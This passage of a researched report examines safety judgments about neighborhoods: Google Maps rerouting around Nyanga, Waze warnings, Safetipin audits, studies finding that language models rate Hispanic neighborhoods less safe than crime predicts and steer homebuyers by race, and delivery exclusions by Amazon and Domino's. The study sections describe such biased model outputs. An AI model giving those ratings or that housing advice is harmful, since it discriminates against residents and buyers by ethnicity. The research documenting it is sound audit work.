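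The directions may have added to the danger. The Zoladzes alleged that gangs chose the road partly because they knew that Google Maps sent tourists along it. If so, sending tourists another way would have made them harder to target, at least for a while, but robbers could also move to the new route. Mokoena acknowledged that the N2 might seem the safest choice only "until crime starts to move on to the N2", and the attack on Vlok had already happened there.

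Tshuma and Marks quote Google and government officials on the change, but no Nyanga residents. A 2023 commentary on Polity criticized the state rather than the app, arguing that the companies were doing more for tourists' safety than the police and that the rerouting showed the government's failure to deal with crime. Rerouting visitors does nothing for residents who face the same robbers, and it may reduce the pressure on officials to act, since attacks on foreigners get more publicity.

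### The Zoladz lawsuit

The Zoladzes sued Google in January 2024 in Santa Clara County, California. According to The Star (2024), they said Google Maps had directed them to turn onto New Eisleben Road, where congestion made it hard to escape. Just before 9 a.m., armed men surrounded their car at a red light, and one threw a paving brick through the window. The brick knocked Jason Zoladz unconscious and broke his jaw into several pieces, which surgeons repaired with four metal plates.

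They mainly argued that Google had been warned. They said a US consular official had told Katharine at the hospital that American and South African officials had been trying for some time to get Google to stop using the route, and that city officials later told them the city had also sought meetings with the company. Google agreed to change the route about three weeks after the attack. A Google spokesman responded that the company took driver safety "very seriously" and considered factors such as road size, directness and travel time.

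In April 2024 Google asked the court to dismiss the case. According to Fin24 (2024), Google argued that it had no legal duty to steer users away from crime hotspots and no control over neighborhoods, and that it could not stop recommending travel through large urban areas without a "profound" effect on them. TopAuto's *Google Maps changes tune on plan to avoid dangerous areas* paraphrases the argument more strongly, reporting that avoiding all high-crime zones would effectively force Google to redline certain areas completely. Google also said the attackers were responsible for the attack.

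Google won an earlier case brought by a pedestrian named Rosenberg, who was hit by a car on a highway that Google Maps had directed her along. According to Enjuris, the court held that Google owed her no duty that could support a negligence claim, partly because Google publishes information to the general public. The court added that Google did not have to anticipate that a user would cross a road without looking for cars. The Zoladzes can argue that their case is different because a tourist cannot see an ambush the way a pedestrian can see traffic, and because, they say, officials had told Google about the danger.

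They also treat Google's promise to avoid hotspots as an admission that it was responsible for preventing foreseeable harm. That argument is weaker, because a company can choose to help without accepting that the law requires it to. California's rules of evidence also generally prevent plaintiffs from using a later safety measure to prove earlier negligence, since companies would otherwise have a reason to leave dangers in place. TopAuto's headline about Google changing its tune therefore overstates the contradiction between the promise and the defense.

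When Google warned about redlining, it was responding to a broader demand than the couple had made. They objected to one route, which had a known pattern of attacks and, they said, several alternatives. Google could have stopped suggesting that route without avoiding every high-crime area. But the warning is more persuasive as a prediction of how companies would behave if courts held them liable for such attacks.

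Suppose a robbery costs a navigation company $2 million in damages, while a three-minute detour costs it 10 cents because annoyed users switch to other apps. The company then saves money by avoiding any area where the risk exceeds 1 robbery in 20 million trips. A driver who puts the same cost on the robbery but values three minutes at $1 would take the detour only if the risk exceeded 1 in 2 million, which is ten times the company's limit. Neither calculation includes the harm to people who live or trade in the avoided area. Limiting the company's legal duty to specific dangers that officials have reported would reduce this incentive, though companies might then stop routing drivers along any road that an official complained about.

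The couple revised their complaint before a hearing planned for May 2024, and TopAuto reported that the case would continue that November. No ruling appears to have been reported since. The underlying problem persists. In October 2026, Caxton Network News' *Private investigator warns motorists against blindly following GPS navigation apps* described how a navigation system had sent a former police officer through Alexandra, a Johannesburg township he did not know.

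### Waze's warnings and Safetipin

In Israel and the West Bank, Waze has a default setting that keeps routes out of areas marked as dangerous for Israelis or closed to them by law, though drivers can switch it off. In 2016, two Israeli soldiers using Waze drove into the Qalandiya refugee camp, where residents attacked their vehicle. A Palestinian man died in the clashes during their rescue. Waze said the setting had been off and the driver had left the suggested route.

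The danger was real, but the setting describes it from an Israeli point of view. Palestinian drivers face other restrictions, including roads and checkpoints closed to them. A map of where Israelis should not go is little help to them, and it marks their towns as places to avoid.

In 2015, a couple near Rio de Janeiro, Brazil, were trying to reach a beachfront avenue, but Waze directed them to a street with the same name in a favela, a poor and often informally built neighborhood. Gunmen fired at their car and killed Regina Múrmura, who was 70. Waze responded that it could not block a destination a driver had chosen, because people who live in such areas need to get home. A feature that only avoided the area on the way to other places would not have helped the couple, because the street in the favela was the address they had selected.

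In 2016, when Rio de Janeiro hosted the Olympics, Waze introduced warnings about the city's high-crime areas. A warning could help a visitor notice a wrong address, and residents can ignore it and drive home. But it also publicly labels the neighborhood as high-crime, and people who have never been there may remember the label.

Safetipin, an Indian project, offers the strongest case for rating places by safety. Kalpana Viswanath and Ashish Basu started it in 2013, after nationwide protests over the gang rape and murder of a student in Delhi. Users score a place on nine things: lighting, openness, how many windows and doors overlook it, how many people are around, whether there are guards or police, the condition of the footpath, access to public transport, the presence of women, and how safe the place feels. Safetipin also collects photographs of streets taken at night from moving cars.

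The audits do not depend on whether victims of harassment go to the police, and women can use the scores to plan a trip. The scores also give city governments a much better idea of what to fix than a crime count does. If a street scores badly because its lamps are broken, the city can repair the lamps, and the next audit will show the improvement.

An auditor's unease may come from prejudice about the people on the street, and a brighter street does not necessarily have fewer attacks. But because the method scores lighting and unease separately, it is possible to check whether a bad rating comes from broken lamps or from the auditor's feelings.

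### What separates the cases

| Case | Who labels the place | Evidence | Area | User's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's patent | The software | Crime statistics, possibly demographics and users' habits | Neighborhood | Can request or reject routes |
| Ghetto Tracker | Site users | Opinion | Part of town | Decides whether to consult it |
| SketchFactor | App users | Reported experiences | Scored places | Decides whether to consult it |
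| Google in Nyanga | Authorities, then Google | Reported attacks | One stretch of road, by Google's account | No opt-out reported |
| Waze in the West Bank | Waze, partly from legal restrictions | Danger to Israelis and bans on entry | Whole towns and camps | Can switch it off |
| Safetipin | Users and the company | Nine observed features | A single spot | Decides whether to consult it |

Knowing who supplied a safety label is not enough to judge whether it is fair. Ghetto Tracker used a seemingly democratic method, ratings by local people, but asked them a question that invited prejudice. Google relied on officials in Cape Town, who knew of real attacks but also had an interest in protecting tourism. The evidence for avoiding New Eisleben Road was much better than anything Ghetto Tracker required, and Google's measure was narrower if it really did drop only one stretch. These differences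 make the Nyanga decision easier to defend, even though it affected a poor township and gave users less choice.

Letting travelers turn off route avoidance helps them more than it helps residents of the avoided areas. A shopkeeper in an area that Waze avoids, for example, cannot switch the setting off for other drivers. Residents need a way to challenge the judgment that their area is unsafe. They could at least add their own reports on SketchFactor, and on Safetipin they can do a new audit after the city repairs the street.

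Google said that it acts on requests from the authorities, but DW, Marks and Tshuma report no date for reviewing the Nyanga decision and no way for residents to have the road restored. A fall in attacks on tourists would not be enough to show that the road had become safer, because fewer tourists might be using it.

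## Do language and vision models judge neighborhoods by who lives there?

When Google dropped a road in Nyanga from its routes, critics could ask which officials had requested the change and which attacks had prompted it. A language model's rating of a neighborhood comes with no such record, and the text the model learned from contains reports of real violence, rumor and prejudice. To find out which of these a rating reflects, researchers have to change what they tell the model about a place and compare its answers with crime records and the census.

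### Ratings with and without the name

Nguyen and Lin ran such a test in their August 2026 study of night-time walking safety, which covered 77 areas of Chicago and 109 neighborhoods of Los Angeles. They gave the seven models each place's coordinates, its name or both. Coordinates identify a location at least as precisely as a name does, so if a model had accurate information about how dangerous each location was, its ratings should have varied about as much in all three versions.

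For each answer, the researchers averaged the ratings from 1 to 10, where 10 is safest, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. If a model put 60% on a 4 and 40% on a 5, its rating was 4.4. This picks up small differences that whole numbers would hide.

When given only coordinates, six of the seven models rated almost every part of Chicago the same. The standard deviation of their ratings, a measure of spread, was between 0.01 and 0.13 points. The exception was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with a spread of 0.67 points. When given names, the seven models had spreads from 0.20 to 1.67 points, with GPT-4o at 1.49. Nguyen and Lin suggest that larger models make more use of coordinates, but DeepSeek V4, which they also class as a frontier model, had a spread of only 0.12 points with coordinates.

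The neighborhood names did carry information about danger. In Chicago, the rank correlation between name-based ratings and the violent crime rate ranged from −0.38 to −0.80, depending on the model. A value of −1 would mean that the model had ranked the neighborhoods exactly by crime rate. Someone trying to avoid recorded violence would do much better using GPT-4o's ratings than guessing.

With all seven models, adding the name also lowered the rating more in parts of Chicago with a larger share of Black residents and parts of Los Angeles with a larger share of Hispanic residents. This alone does not prove prejudice, since neighborhood crime rates and ethnic makeup are often correlated.

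### Separating ethnicity from crime

Nguyen and Lin used a regression to estimate how the rating changes with the share of Hispanic residents when crime and income stay the same. They also paired neighborhoods that had similar rates of violent crime, one at least half Hispanic and the other at most a quarter Hispanic. They found 28 such pairs in Los Angeles.

| Model | Rank correlation with violent crime | Change in rating per step in Hispanic share | Average gap in matched pairs |
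|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.40 | −0.06 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.58 | −0.29 | −0.76 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.12 | −0.19 | −0.31 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −0.38 | −0.62 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.57 | −0.44 | −1.19 |
| GPT-4o | −0.73 | −0.49 | −1.87 |
| DeepSeek V4 | −0.70 | −0.52 | −2.30 |

The third column shows the regression estimates, where a step is one standard deviation, or about 26 percentage points. All seven estimates are negative, and none of their 95% confidence intervals includes zero. If two Los Angeles neighborhoods had the same crime rate and household income, but one was 11% Hispanic and the other 78%, GPT-4o-mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o, would rate the second 1.14 points less safe. That is about the gap that differences in crime alone would produce between the city's safest and most dangerous neighborhoods.

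The matched pairs show a gap in the same direction in every model. When the researchers gave the models only coordinates, the gap vanished for six models and was 0.34 points for GPT-4o, so most of the penalty depends on the neighborhood's name. The gaps in the pairs are wider than the regression estimates partly because the pairs contrast very different neighborhoods and do not adjust for income. A model can apply the penalty even if it has learned little about the city. Qwen2.5-7B's ratings had no reliable relationship with crime in Los Angeles, but they still fell as the Hispanic share rose.

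The results for Chicago were less clear because the share of Black residents there correlates strongly with violent crime (r = 0.75). Segregation has left few areas with high crime and few Black residents, so the researchers found only eight usable pairs. In the regression, only GPT-4o rated areas with more Black residents lower than crime and income predicted.

Nguyen and Lin conclude that race and crime are too entangled in Chicago to settle the question. But their Chicago interval for GPT-4o-mini runs from a penalty of 0.10 points to a bonus of 0.43, so a penalty as large as the 0.44 points the model applied in Los Angeles looks unlikely. This assumes, as the regression does, that ratings fall in a straight line as crime rises. The firm evidence of a penalty that crime doesn't explain is limited to Hispanic neighborhoods in one city.

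### Does the penalty come from policing or from the name?

Recorded crime partly reflects where police patrol, so a model might look biased or unbiased only because the crime data are skewed. To check this, Nguyen and Lin compared homicides, which nearly always reach the police, with offences that officers mostly find themselves, such as trespassing and, in Chicago, drug crimes. If the models' caution came from heavy policing, neighborhoods with more offences found by officers should get lower ratings than others with the same homicide rate.

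They did not. In Los Angeles, where the rates of homicides and of offences found by officers are nearly independent (r = 0.18), all seven models gave lower ratings where there were more homicides and, if anything, slightly higher ones where officers found more offences. But the Los Angeles data leave out drug and vice crimes, so the comparison depends mainly on trespassing. The test also shows only that the models' caution follows homicides more closely than patrols, not whether homicides justify the extra caution about Hispanic neighborhoods.

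The same study mapped where GPT-4o-mini was more cautious than crime predicted. In Chicago, these areas were concentrated on the South and West Sides, where many Black residents live, and the pattern remained when homicides replaced violent crime as the measure. But the map does not adjust for income, and the regression that does showed no racial penalty for this model in Chicago.

The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to rate neighborhoods after placing each name in the wrong city. For example, they asked about "the Englewood neighborhood of Los Angeles", although the Englewood in their data is in Chicago. The ratings barely changed and correlated at 0.89 with those for the right city. The wrong-city ratings still followed crime in the neighborhood's real city, and names from Los Angeles kept their ethnic penalty when the prompt placed them in Chicago.

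The researchers take this as evidence that the model bases its safety judgment on the neighborhood's name rather than its location. A more charitable reading is that the model treated the wrong city as a mistake and answered about the Englewood in its training data. Either way, the name outweighed the city in the prompt, so a place that shares its name with a notorious neighborhood elsewhere could get the same bad rating.

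They then told GPT-4o-mini each neighborhood's actual crime rank within its city. If the model had been using the name only as a substitute for missing crime data, this should have made the name irrelevant. In Chicago, the correlation between the name's effect and the share of Black residents did weaken, from −0.50 to −0.33. In Los Angeles, the correlation with the share of Hispanic residents strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68, and neighborhoods with a larger Hispanic share still got lower ratings than others with the same stated crime rank. Adding the crime rank to the prompt therefore did not remove the bias. Both this test and the name transplant covered only GPT-4o-mini.

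A neighborhood's fame does not explain the penalty either. GPT-4o-mini's result in Los Angeles barely changed after controlling for how often people look up a neighborhood on Wikipedia and how often its name appears in a large collection of training text.

### Why hiding the name does not help

If the name brings the penalty with it, a developer might remove the name and send only coordinates. An invented example with three neighborhoods shows the cost:

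| Neighborhood | Violent crime | Hispanic share | Rating with name | Rating with coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Low | 10% | 7 | 6 |
| B | Low | 80% | 6 | 6 |
| C | High | 10% | 5 | 6 |

Hiding the names closes the unfair gap between A and B, but it also removes the warning about C. Similarly, most models in the study rated places so evenly without names that a route planner using the ratings would have treated the whole city alike. A model's knowledge of crime and its stereotypes both depend on the name, so hiding the name removes both. A developer with good crime figures could use those directly instead of asking a language model, but the ratings would then reflect the gaps in police records.

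Better models may not fix this. Nguyen and Lin tested how well each model could place neighborhoods in the right part of the city and tell real names from invented ones such as "Ferncroft Heights". The models that scored higher on geography generally had a larger ethnic penalty. The strongest correlation, −0.94, was between scores on a city's regions and the name's effect in Los Angeles. In Chicago the same correlation was only −0.47, which could easily be chance with seven models. These results are a good reason to test newer models, but not enough to predict how they will do.

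Such tests are needed because six of the seven models date from 2024 and none is close to the strongest systems of late 2026. The prompts were all in English, and each was a single question that required a single number as its answer, whereas a chatbot in ordinary use can ask which street the user means or add a caveat. The wording mattered less, since in Chicago none of ten versions of the question, including ones about a child walking or someone renting a home, reversed the main pattern in any model that gave varied answers.

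A stronger objection is that violent crimes per 1,000 residents don't measure the risk to someone walking alone at night. The rate includes assaults indoors and in daylight, and the Los Angeles count also includes offences between intimate partners. If street robbery at night is more concentrated in Hispanic neighborhoods than violent crime as a whole, part of the measured penalty is justified caution, but if it is less concentrated, the true penalty is larger than measured.

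### Steering homebuyers

Advice about where to live can also hide a safety judgment. In *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment*, Samad, Lam and colleagues (2026) tested seven models for racial steering, the practice of guiding homebuyers toward or away from areas because of their race. The Fair Housing Act forbids steering. The researchers work for the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination.

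The prompts told the model to act as a real estate agent in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York and asked for five ZIP codes for a buyer from another state. The buyer was Black, Hispanic, white or of no stated race. The simplest prompt gave no other details. A longer one added one of four sets of preferences, such as a quiet area with good schools and a strong sense of safety and community. The longest also told the model to infer the buyer's priorities before answering. Running each combination 20 times produced 2,880 answers per model and 20,160 in all.

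The researchers then calculated how often each ZIP code came up and correlated that with the share of its residents who belonged to the buyer's own group. The table counts the statistically significant results. Each cell covers 28 combinations of model and city.

| Prompt | Black buyers | Hispanic buyers | White buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race only | 6 toward own group, 0 away | 5 toward, 1 away | 6 toward, 0 away |
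| Race and wishes | 6 toward, 2 away | 1 toward, 5 away | 10 toward, 1 away |
| Race, wishes and inferred priorities | 5 toward, 0 away | 1 toward, 4 away | 10 toward, 0 away |

Chance alone would produce one or two significant results per cell, so the pattern is real, but most models in most cities did not steer to a statistically significant degree. The extra context affected the three groups very differently. It made models more likely to recommend white areas to white buyers, but turned several models away from recommending Hispanic areas to Hispanic buyers.

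The results for white buyers are ambiguous because a model that recommends mostly white areas to everyone will show a high correlation for them even if it treats all buyers the same. In Houston, with the longest prompt, some models' recommendations for Black and Hispanic buyers leaned toward white areas too. An earlier audit of GPT-4 by Liu, So, Hosoi and D'Ignazio (2024) found that its default recommendations most resembled those it gave to white buyers.

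When homebuyers in Chicago asked for safety, quiet and good schools, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet guided Black buyers to majority-Black ZIP codes on the South Side, but guided Hispanic buyers, white buyers and buyers of no stated race mainly to the North Side. The South Side ZIP codes often scored poorly on an index built from income, unemployment, home ownership and similar measures. When buyers instead asked for a home within their budget and 30 minutes from downtown, the models tended not to steer them by race, except in Houston. Unlike a commuting time, "safety" and "community" are open to interpretation, so a model's answer can depend on assumptions about what a Black family would want.

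Samad and colleagues explain the differences between cities through place identity, geographers' term for how people's sense of themselves relates to where they live. A city's identity develops from its history, culture, boundaries and economy. On this account, a model has learned a composite picture of each city, including ideas about who belongs where, and this picture affects how it responds to the buyer's wishes. The same Black buyer can therefore be treated differently in Los Angeles and Houston. In Los Angeles, Mistral Large's recommendations correlated at 0.90 with the Black share of residents, while in Houston, adding the buyer's wishes shifted two models' recommendations away from Black areas.

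The idea fits these results, but the study does not test it against other explanations. The paper suggests that rapid gentrification may have made Houston different, but does not measure this. Some of the correlations also come from very little data. Judging by its p-value, the 0.90 correlation in Los Angeles is based on only about eight ZIP codes. Still, results differ enough between cities that an auditor who tests a model in one city cannot assume the result holds in another.

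Real users rarely tell a chatbot their race. The chatbot would more often have to infer it from a name, writing style or facts saved from earlier conversations, which the experiment did not test. The models also had no internet access, and newer versions have since replaced them.

### How votes on photographs became safety scores

People also judge neighborhoods partly by who lives there. In *Seeing Disorder* (2004), the sociologists Robert Sampson and Stephen Raudenbush compared the disorder people perceived in about 500 small areas of Chicago with the disorder found by independent observation. According to Nguyen and Lin's summary, perceived disorder rose with the concentration of minority residents and of poverty, even after the sociologists accounted for observed disorder. Quillian and Pager (2001) found that people in Chicago, Seattle and Baltimore thought crime was worse in neighborhoods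 with more young Black men, regardless of independent measures of crime.

A computer vision model trained on people's impressions will also learn the prejudices behind them. Many models that rate how safe a street looks were trained on data from Place Pulse, a project that began at MIT. For *The Collaborative Image of The City*, Salesses, Schechtner and Hidalgo (2013) built a website that showed visitors two street photographs, without revealing the locations, and asked "Which place looks safer?" It also asked which looked more upper-class and which more unique. The site collected 208,738 votes from 7,872 people in 91 countries on 4,136 images of New York, Boston and the Austrian cities of Linz and Salzburg.

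The researchers turned the votes into a score from 0 to 10 for each image:

Q = 10/3 × (W + average W of the images it beat − average L of the images it lost to + 1)

W is the share of comparisons that an image won, and L is the share that it lost. The two averages adjust for how strong the competing images were. Suppose an image won 60% of its comparisons, the images it beat had won 50% of theirs on average, and the images it lost to had lost 30% of theirs on average. Its score is 10/3 × (0.6 + 0.5 − 0.3 + 1) = 6.

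Streets that looked safer to voters also tended to look more upper-class. The scores for "upper-class" accounted for 69% of the variation in the scores for "safer", so a model that learns from these votes to recognize unsafe streets will largely learn to recognize poor ones. The votes did contain some information about danger, since they were related to the number of homicides in New York ZIP codes even after the researchers adjusted for income, population, area and age.

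About three quarters of the voters were men, and the median age was 28. Voters gave similar scores regardless of gender, age or whether they were in the United States. The site did not ask about race, so nobody can check whether Black and white voters saw the same streets as unsafe.

According to *Streetscape perception conditions the causal impacts of low-stress bicycle infrastructure*, the much larger second version, Place Pulse 2.0, has 110,988 images from 56 cities and about 1.17 million comparisons. Developers use the resulting scores as labels to train vision models to predict a photograph's score. The trained models can then score any street that someone has photographed. One team used models trained on Place Pulse 2.0 to score images from 688 cities.

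The scores may not match what local people feel. Quintana and Gu surveyed people of 45 nationalities for *Global urban visual perception varies across demographics and personalities* and found that impressions of streets vary with demographics and personality. Models trained on existing global datasets tended to overestimate positive impressions, including safety, and underestimate negative ones. A route planner that relied on such a model could send users down streets they find more frightening than the model predicted.

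### Do vision models read the street or recognize the place?

Vision-language models, which take both pictures and text, can rate a photograph without training on Place Pulse. But they can extract little information about crime from street photographs. In *CityLens*, Liu, Pang and colleagues (2025) had 17 models score photographs on 13 visible features, such as greenery, facades and sidewalks, and used the scores to predict facts about each area. The scores explained up to 59% of the variation in building height, but at most 11% of the variation in violent crime.

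Models' agreement with people's impressions is also limited. *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (Mushkani, 2025) compared seven models with 12 Montreal residents on 100 street scenes. Most models did better on visible features, such as vegetation, than on subjective impressions. They also tended to do better where the residents agreed with each other. The best model averaged only 0.31 across all 30 questions, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In a 2026 paper on the same data, *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*, Mushkani argues that benchmarks should include the disagreement between people along with the models' scores. If half the residents find a square comfortable and half do not, a single "correct" answer hides that disagreement.

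*AI Sees Your Location*, by Huang, Huang and colleagues, found that models could name the city in a photograph with up to 53.8% accuracy, and did better in rich and densely populated places. Removing a place's name from the prompt may therefore not stop a model from using the place's reputation.

Models rate the same picture differently when the prompt names the place. According to Tan's *Seeing the City or Recognizing the Place?* (2026), Kim, Li and colleagues (2026) found that adding location information lowered ratings of wealth and beauty for African cities and raised them for cities in Asia and North America. In tests for *UrbanFeel* (2025), the direction differed between models. Naming the city made two models' judgments more favorable in most cities but made those of GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-VL less favorable. GPT-4o's ratings of wealth fell sharply for scenes labeled Paris or Milan, sometimes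 below those for Cape Town. The paper attributes this to an ordinary street looking disappointing next to a famous name.

Tan tested which source three models relied on by swapping the photographs and keeping the rest of the prompt. Accuracy in identifying the type of building fell by 59 to 67 percentage points, so the models had been using the photographs. When estimating an area's population, two of the three models did about as well with photographs of a different city as long as the prompt still named the right one, so they seem to have relied on the city's name. Tan also added false official records to the prompt. On road damage, GPT-4o-mini followed the false record in almost every case and Qwen3.5 Flash in 42% of cases, whatever the photograph showed.

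None of Tan's tasks involved safety. But safety is more like population than building type, because a photograph does not show it directly. If models treat safety as they treat population, a line in the prompt about a district's bad reputation could outweigh a photograph of a quiet, well-lit street.

These image studies mostly compare cities or visible features. None of them tests whether changing only the apparent race of the people on a street changes how safe a model rates it. That experiment would show whether vision models repeat the pattern Sampson and Raudenbush found in people.

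A September 2026 benchmark varies the person while keeping the scene the same, but it tests decisions about individual pedestrians, not judgments of places. In *LLM-Driven Autonomous Vehicles Can Inherit Human Driver Biases in Pedestrian Yielding*, Yoldas, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took 3,157 written descriptions of a pedestrian about to cross, added traits such as gender, ethnicity or disability, and asked four language models whether the car should stop. Answers from Qwen-3, a small model, were to stop for 92% of pedestrians whose gender was not given, 61% of those described as female and 10% of those described as paralysed. The other three models' answers were to stop almost every time for most groups, and most of GPT-4o's differences between groups were not statistically significant. The models answered questions about text and did not control a car, so the results show a risk for developers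 to test for, not how vehicles now on the road behave.

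## Where do delivery fleets and driverless cars decline to go, and what rules bind them?

The language models in these tests could only give advice, but a company with its own vans can act on a safety judgment by keeping them out of an area. Residents may never learn why their parcels are late. Amazon did this in Washington, DC, in 2022. The case is well documented because the city's attorney general, Brian Schwalb, sued the company and published delivery figures from before and after the change.

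### Amazon's vans in Washington

Axios reported that the two ZIP codes, 20019 and 20020, include the neighborhoods of Anacostia, Deanwood, Kenilworth and Fort Dupont. They make up two-thirds of the city east of the Anacostia River, according to a court filing quoted by Smart Cities Dive. Nearly half of their residents belong to Prime, Amazon's fast-delivery subscription, which costs $139 a year. *Lawsuit* (Hadero, 2024) reports that the city argues these residents rely on Amazon more than most customers because they have fewer shops nearby.

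From June 2022, Amazon used only outside carriers, such as UPS and the Postal Service, to deliver Prime packages in the D.C. ZIP codes 20019 and 20020. Delivery continued but became much slower. According to the D.C. Office of the Attorney General, more than 72% of Prime packages there arrived within two days in 2021. In 2023, only 25% did so in 20019 and 24% in 20020. The citywide share had risen to more than 74%, so a general slowdown cannot explain the drop.

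Amazon replied that since 2022 it had delivered nearly 1.5 million products within two days to Prime customers in the two ZIP codes. That does not contradict the city's figures, because Amazon did not give the total number of products ordered, so the share that arrived within two days is unknown. The city also counted packages rather than products, and one package can hold several products.

Amazon did not deny withdrawing its vans. Its spokesperson, Kelly Nantel, cited "specific and targeted acts against drivers delivering Amazon packages" and said the company had acted only to protect them. Kelley Drye's *DC AG Sues Amazon for Failing to Deliver Prime Membership Benefits*, a law firm's summary of the case, mentions alleged carjackings. But Nantel's statement did not include the number of attacks or deliveries, so nobody outside the company could calculate the risk per trip or compare it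 with other districts. The outside carriers' drivers kept delivering to the same streets. They may have been safer in vehicles without Amazon's name, or they may have taken on some of the danger Amazon's drivers had faced.

Schwalb did not challenge the withdrawal itself. He said that Amazon had "every right to make operational changes", and his office accepted that companies may make such changes to protect employees. The suit alleged deception under the city's Consumer Protection Procedures Act:

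- Amazon kept advertising fast delivery to people whose parcels it knew would be much slower.
- It told neither existing nor new members about the exclusion.
- When members complained, its representatives said that the delays were "never on purpose" or implied that they were one-off problems.

To win, the city had to show that Amazon's statements or omissions tended to mislead customers about something important. The claim did not depend on race, though lawyers from the office's civil rights section worked on the case.

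Amazon's main defense to the charge of deception was that shoppers see an estimated delivery date before they order. But that date covers only one parcel. A shopper can't learn from it that most of her later parcels will be slow too, or that her address is the cause, and she may have paid for a year's membership before she sees it.

The exclusion ended in April 2026, and Schwalb announced the settlement on October 1. The Washington blog PoPville reprinted his announcement (Prince Of Petworth, 2026, *DC AG*). Of the $8.25 million, $7.25 million goes to members as refunds and $1 million to the city as penalties. Affected residents get back nearly half of the membership fees they paid during the exclusion. An equal split among 48,000 members would be about $151 each, slightly more than one year's fee, but the actual payments depend on how long each person was a member.

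The settlement does not bar Amazon from excluding the same ZIP codes again. If Amazon does, the settlement's safeguards are meant to let customers make informed decisions about Prime. A resident who received proper notice could cancel her membership or shop elsewhere, but her parcels would not arrive any faster. No court decided whether the attacks justified the exclusion or whether it was discriminatory.

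Amazon may have treated other ZIP codes similarly. *Amazon Lawsuit Alleges Prime Members in Certain Zip Codes Denied Fast Shipping* describes a private suit on behalf of Prime members in any of Amazon's excluded ZIP codes nationwide, which also concerns what Amazon told its members. Kelley Drye warns companies that attorneys general may see an internal policy as a sign of deception if it serves some groups of customers differently, and advises them to disclose such policies repeatedly and conspicuously.

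### The same-day delivery maps of 2016

Amazon had faced a similar complaint before, though that one involved no claim about safety. In 2016 Bloomberg compared the ZIP codes where Amazon offered same-day delivery with census data. Hadero recounts that in cities such as Atlanta and Chicago, Black residents were about half as likely as white residents to live in a neighborhood with the service. In Boston, Amazon left out Roxbury, a largely Black neighborhood, while serving the neighborhoods around it.

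Amazon told Bloomberg that it did not consider race, and that it chose areas by the number of Prime members and their distance from a warehouse. Distance is a poor explanation for Roxbury's exclusion, since vans were already driving to places on every side of it. Membership is a better explanation, but it may be a proxy for income and can create a feedback loop. Suppose Amazon offers same-day delivery wherever at least 30% of households have Prime. A district at 32% gets the service, which leads more households to join and raises membership to 45%. Residents of a district at 28% have less reason to join because they don't get the service, and the next year's figures seem to confirm that demand there is low.

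Amazon soon extended the service to Roxbury, the Bronx and Chicago's South Side after local politicians objected. The speed of the change suggests the gaps were business choices rather than practical limits. The maps showed unequal access but gave no evidence that anyone at Amazon had rated the excluded areas as dangerous.

A year later, the local news site DCist reported that Amazon's now-closed restaurant delivery service left out some Washington neighborhoods, including one of the two ZIP codes in Schwalb's suit. At least two Amazon services have therefore excluded parts of the city, though only the 2022 exclusion has a publicly stated safety reason.

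### Pizza in the red zone

Pizza companies automated safety judgments long before route-planning apps existed. Time reported that in the 1990s most Domino's stores used software that colored streets by risk. A Domino's in San Francisco and another company, Mr. Pizza Man, refused to deliver to William Fobbs, who lived in a mostly Black area near Candlestick Park. Domino's had "red-zoned" much of his neighborhood. Fobbs's grandmother, Willie Kennedy, had served on the city's Board of Supervisors and persuaded the board to pass what Time called the country's first ordinance on the subject.

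San Francisco generally forbids a business to refuse home delivery to any residential address within its normal service range. The business also may not draw that range to exclude a neighborhood because of its residents' race, national origin, religion, disability or several other traits. If a business regularly advertises citywide delivery, the whole city counts as its range.

Much of the rule's effect comes from the last provision, which prevents a company that advertises citywide from quietly excluding a few streets. But the list of forbidden grounds includes neither income nor crime. A company that has never advertised citywide could limit its service to districts with little recorded crime, and a resident outside them would have to show that the company excluded the area because of race or another listed trait.

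A refusal can also last a single night. During the Los Angeles riots of 1992, a Pizza Hut in Pittsburgh told Carl Truss, who lived in a mostly Black part of the city, that it was too dangerous to deliver to him that night. After more than four years of investigation, the director of Pittsburgh's human relations commission considered the refusal illegal. Reiland (1997), in *Dying for a Pizza*, objected that the government was attacking businesses instead of fighting crime. The riots were more than 2,000 miles away, which weakens the store's reason for refusing, though drivers do face real danger and a store has little time to judge it on such a night.

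The Justice Department (2000) received a complaint that Domino's limits on delivery had a discriminatory effect on African Americans. It reached an agreement with the company in June 2000 without suing. Domino's promised a nationwide policy that would allow its more than 650 company stores and 3,900 franchises to limit delivery only for legitimate concerns about drivers' safety.

The resulting procedure required Domino's staff to identify areas with an unreasonable risk of harm, assess the degree of risk and name a person to investigate. The company accepted only documented concerns, and it planned to monitor each delivery limit, be ready to change it and seek the community's help with the underlying problem. A store that wanted a limit called a hotline, which sent a written report to the director of safety and security. The Justice Department also recorded Domino's commitment to teach stores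 that these decisions must be based on factors unrelated to a neighborhood's racial composition.

Written reasons and monitoring would have answered some of the questions Amazon's statement left open in 2024. But under Domino's *Delivery Area Security* manual, a store kept these records only while a limit was in force and for three months afterward, or longer if it expected to need them for a lawsuit. An auditor who arrived a year after a store lifted its limit might have found no records to check.

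A Domino's spokesperson told Pizza Marketplace that the department had found that the company's practices were based on drivers' safety "and nothing else". The department's own announcement describes only a complaint resolved by agreement. The spokesperson also said that the policy relied on crime statistics for each area. A store that used raw counts could have mistaken a busy area for a dangerous one, and none of those crimes may have involved a driver.

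A company that delivers everywhere can still face claims of discrimination. Team Washington, a Domino's franchise in Washington, served all parts of the city but let drivers decide at each address whether to go to the door or ask the customer to pay in the street. According to Just Food, a customer named Jim Bell sued for $30 million, alleging that a driver had asked him to pay outside because of his race. The policy was better than a red zone in that it excluded no neighborhood, but it relied on hundreds of quick decisions by drivers, which are harder to audit than one written rule.

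### Taxis that would not take the fare

Taxi drivers made the same kind of decision at the curb, where they could see the passenger and hear the destination. New York's rules require yellow-cab drivers to take passengers anywhere in the five boroughs. In 1999 the actor Danny Glover complained that cabs had passed or refused him, and the city sent out undercover officers to catch drivers who turned passengers away.

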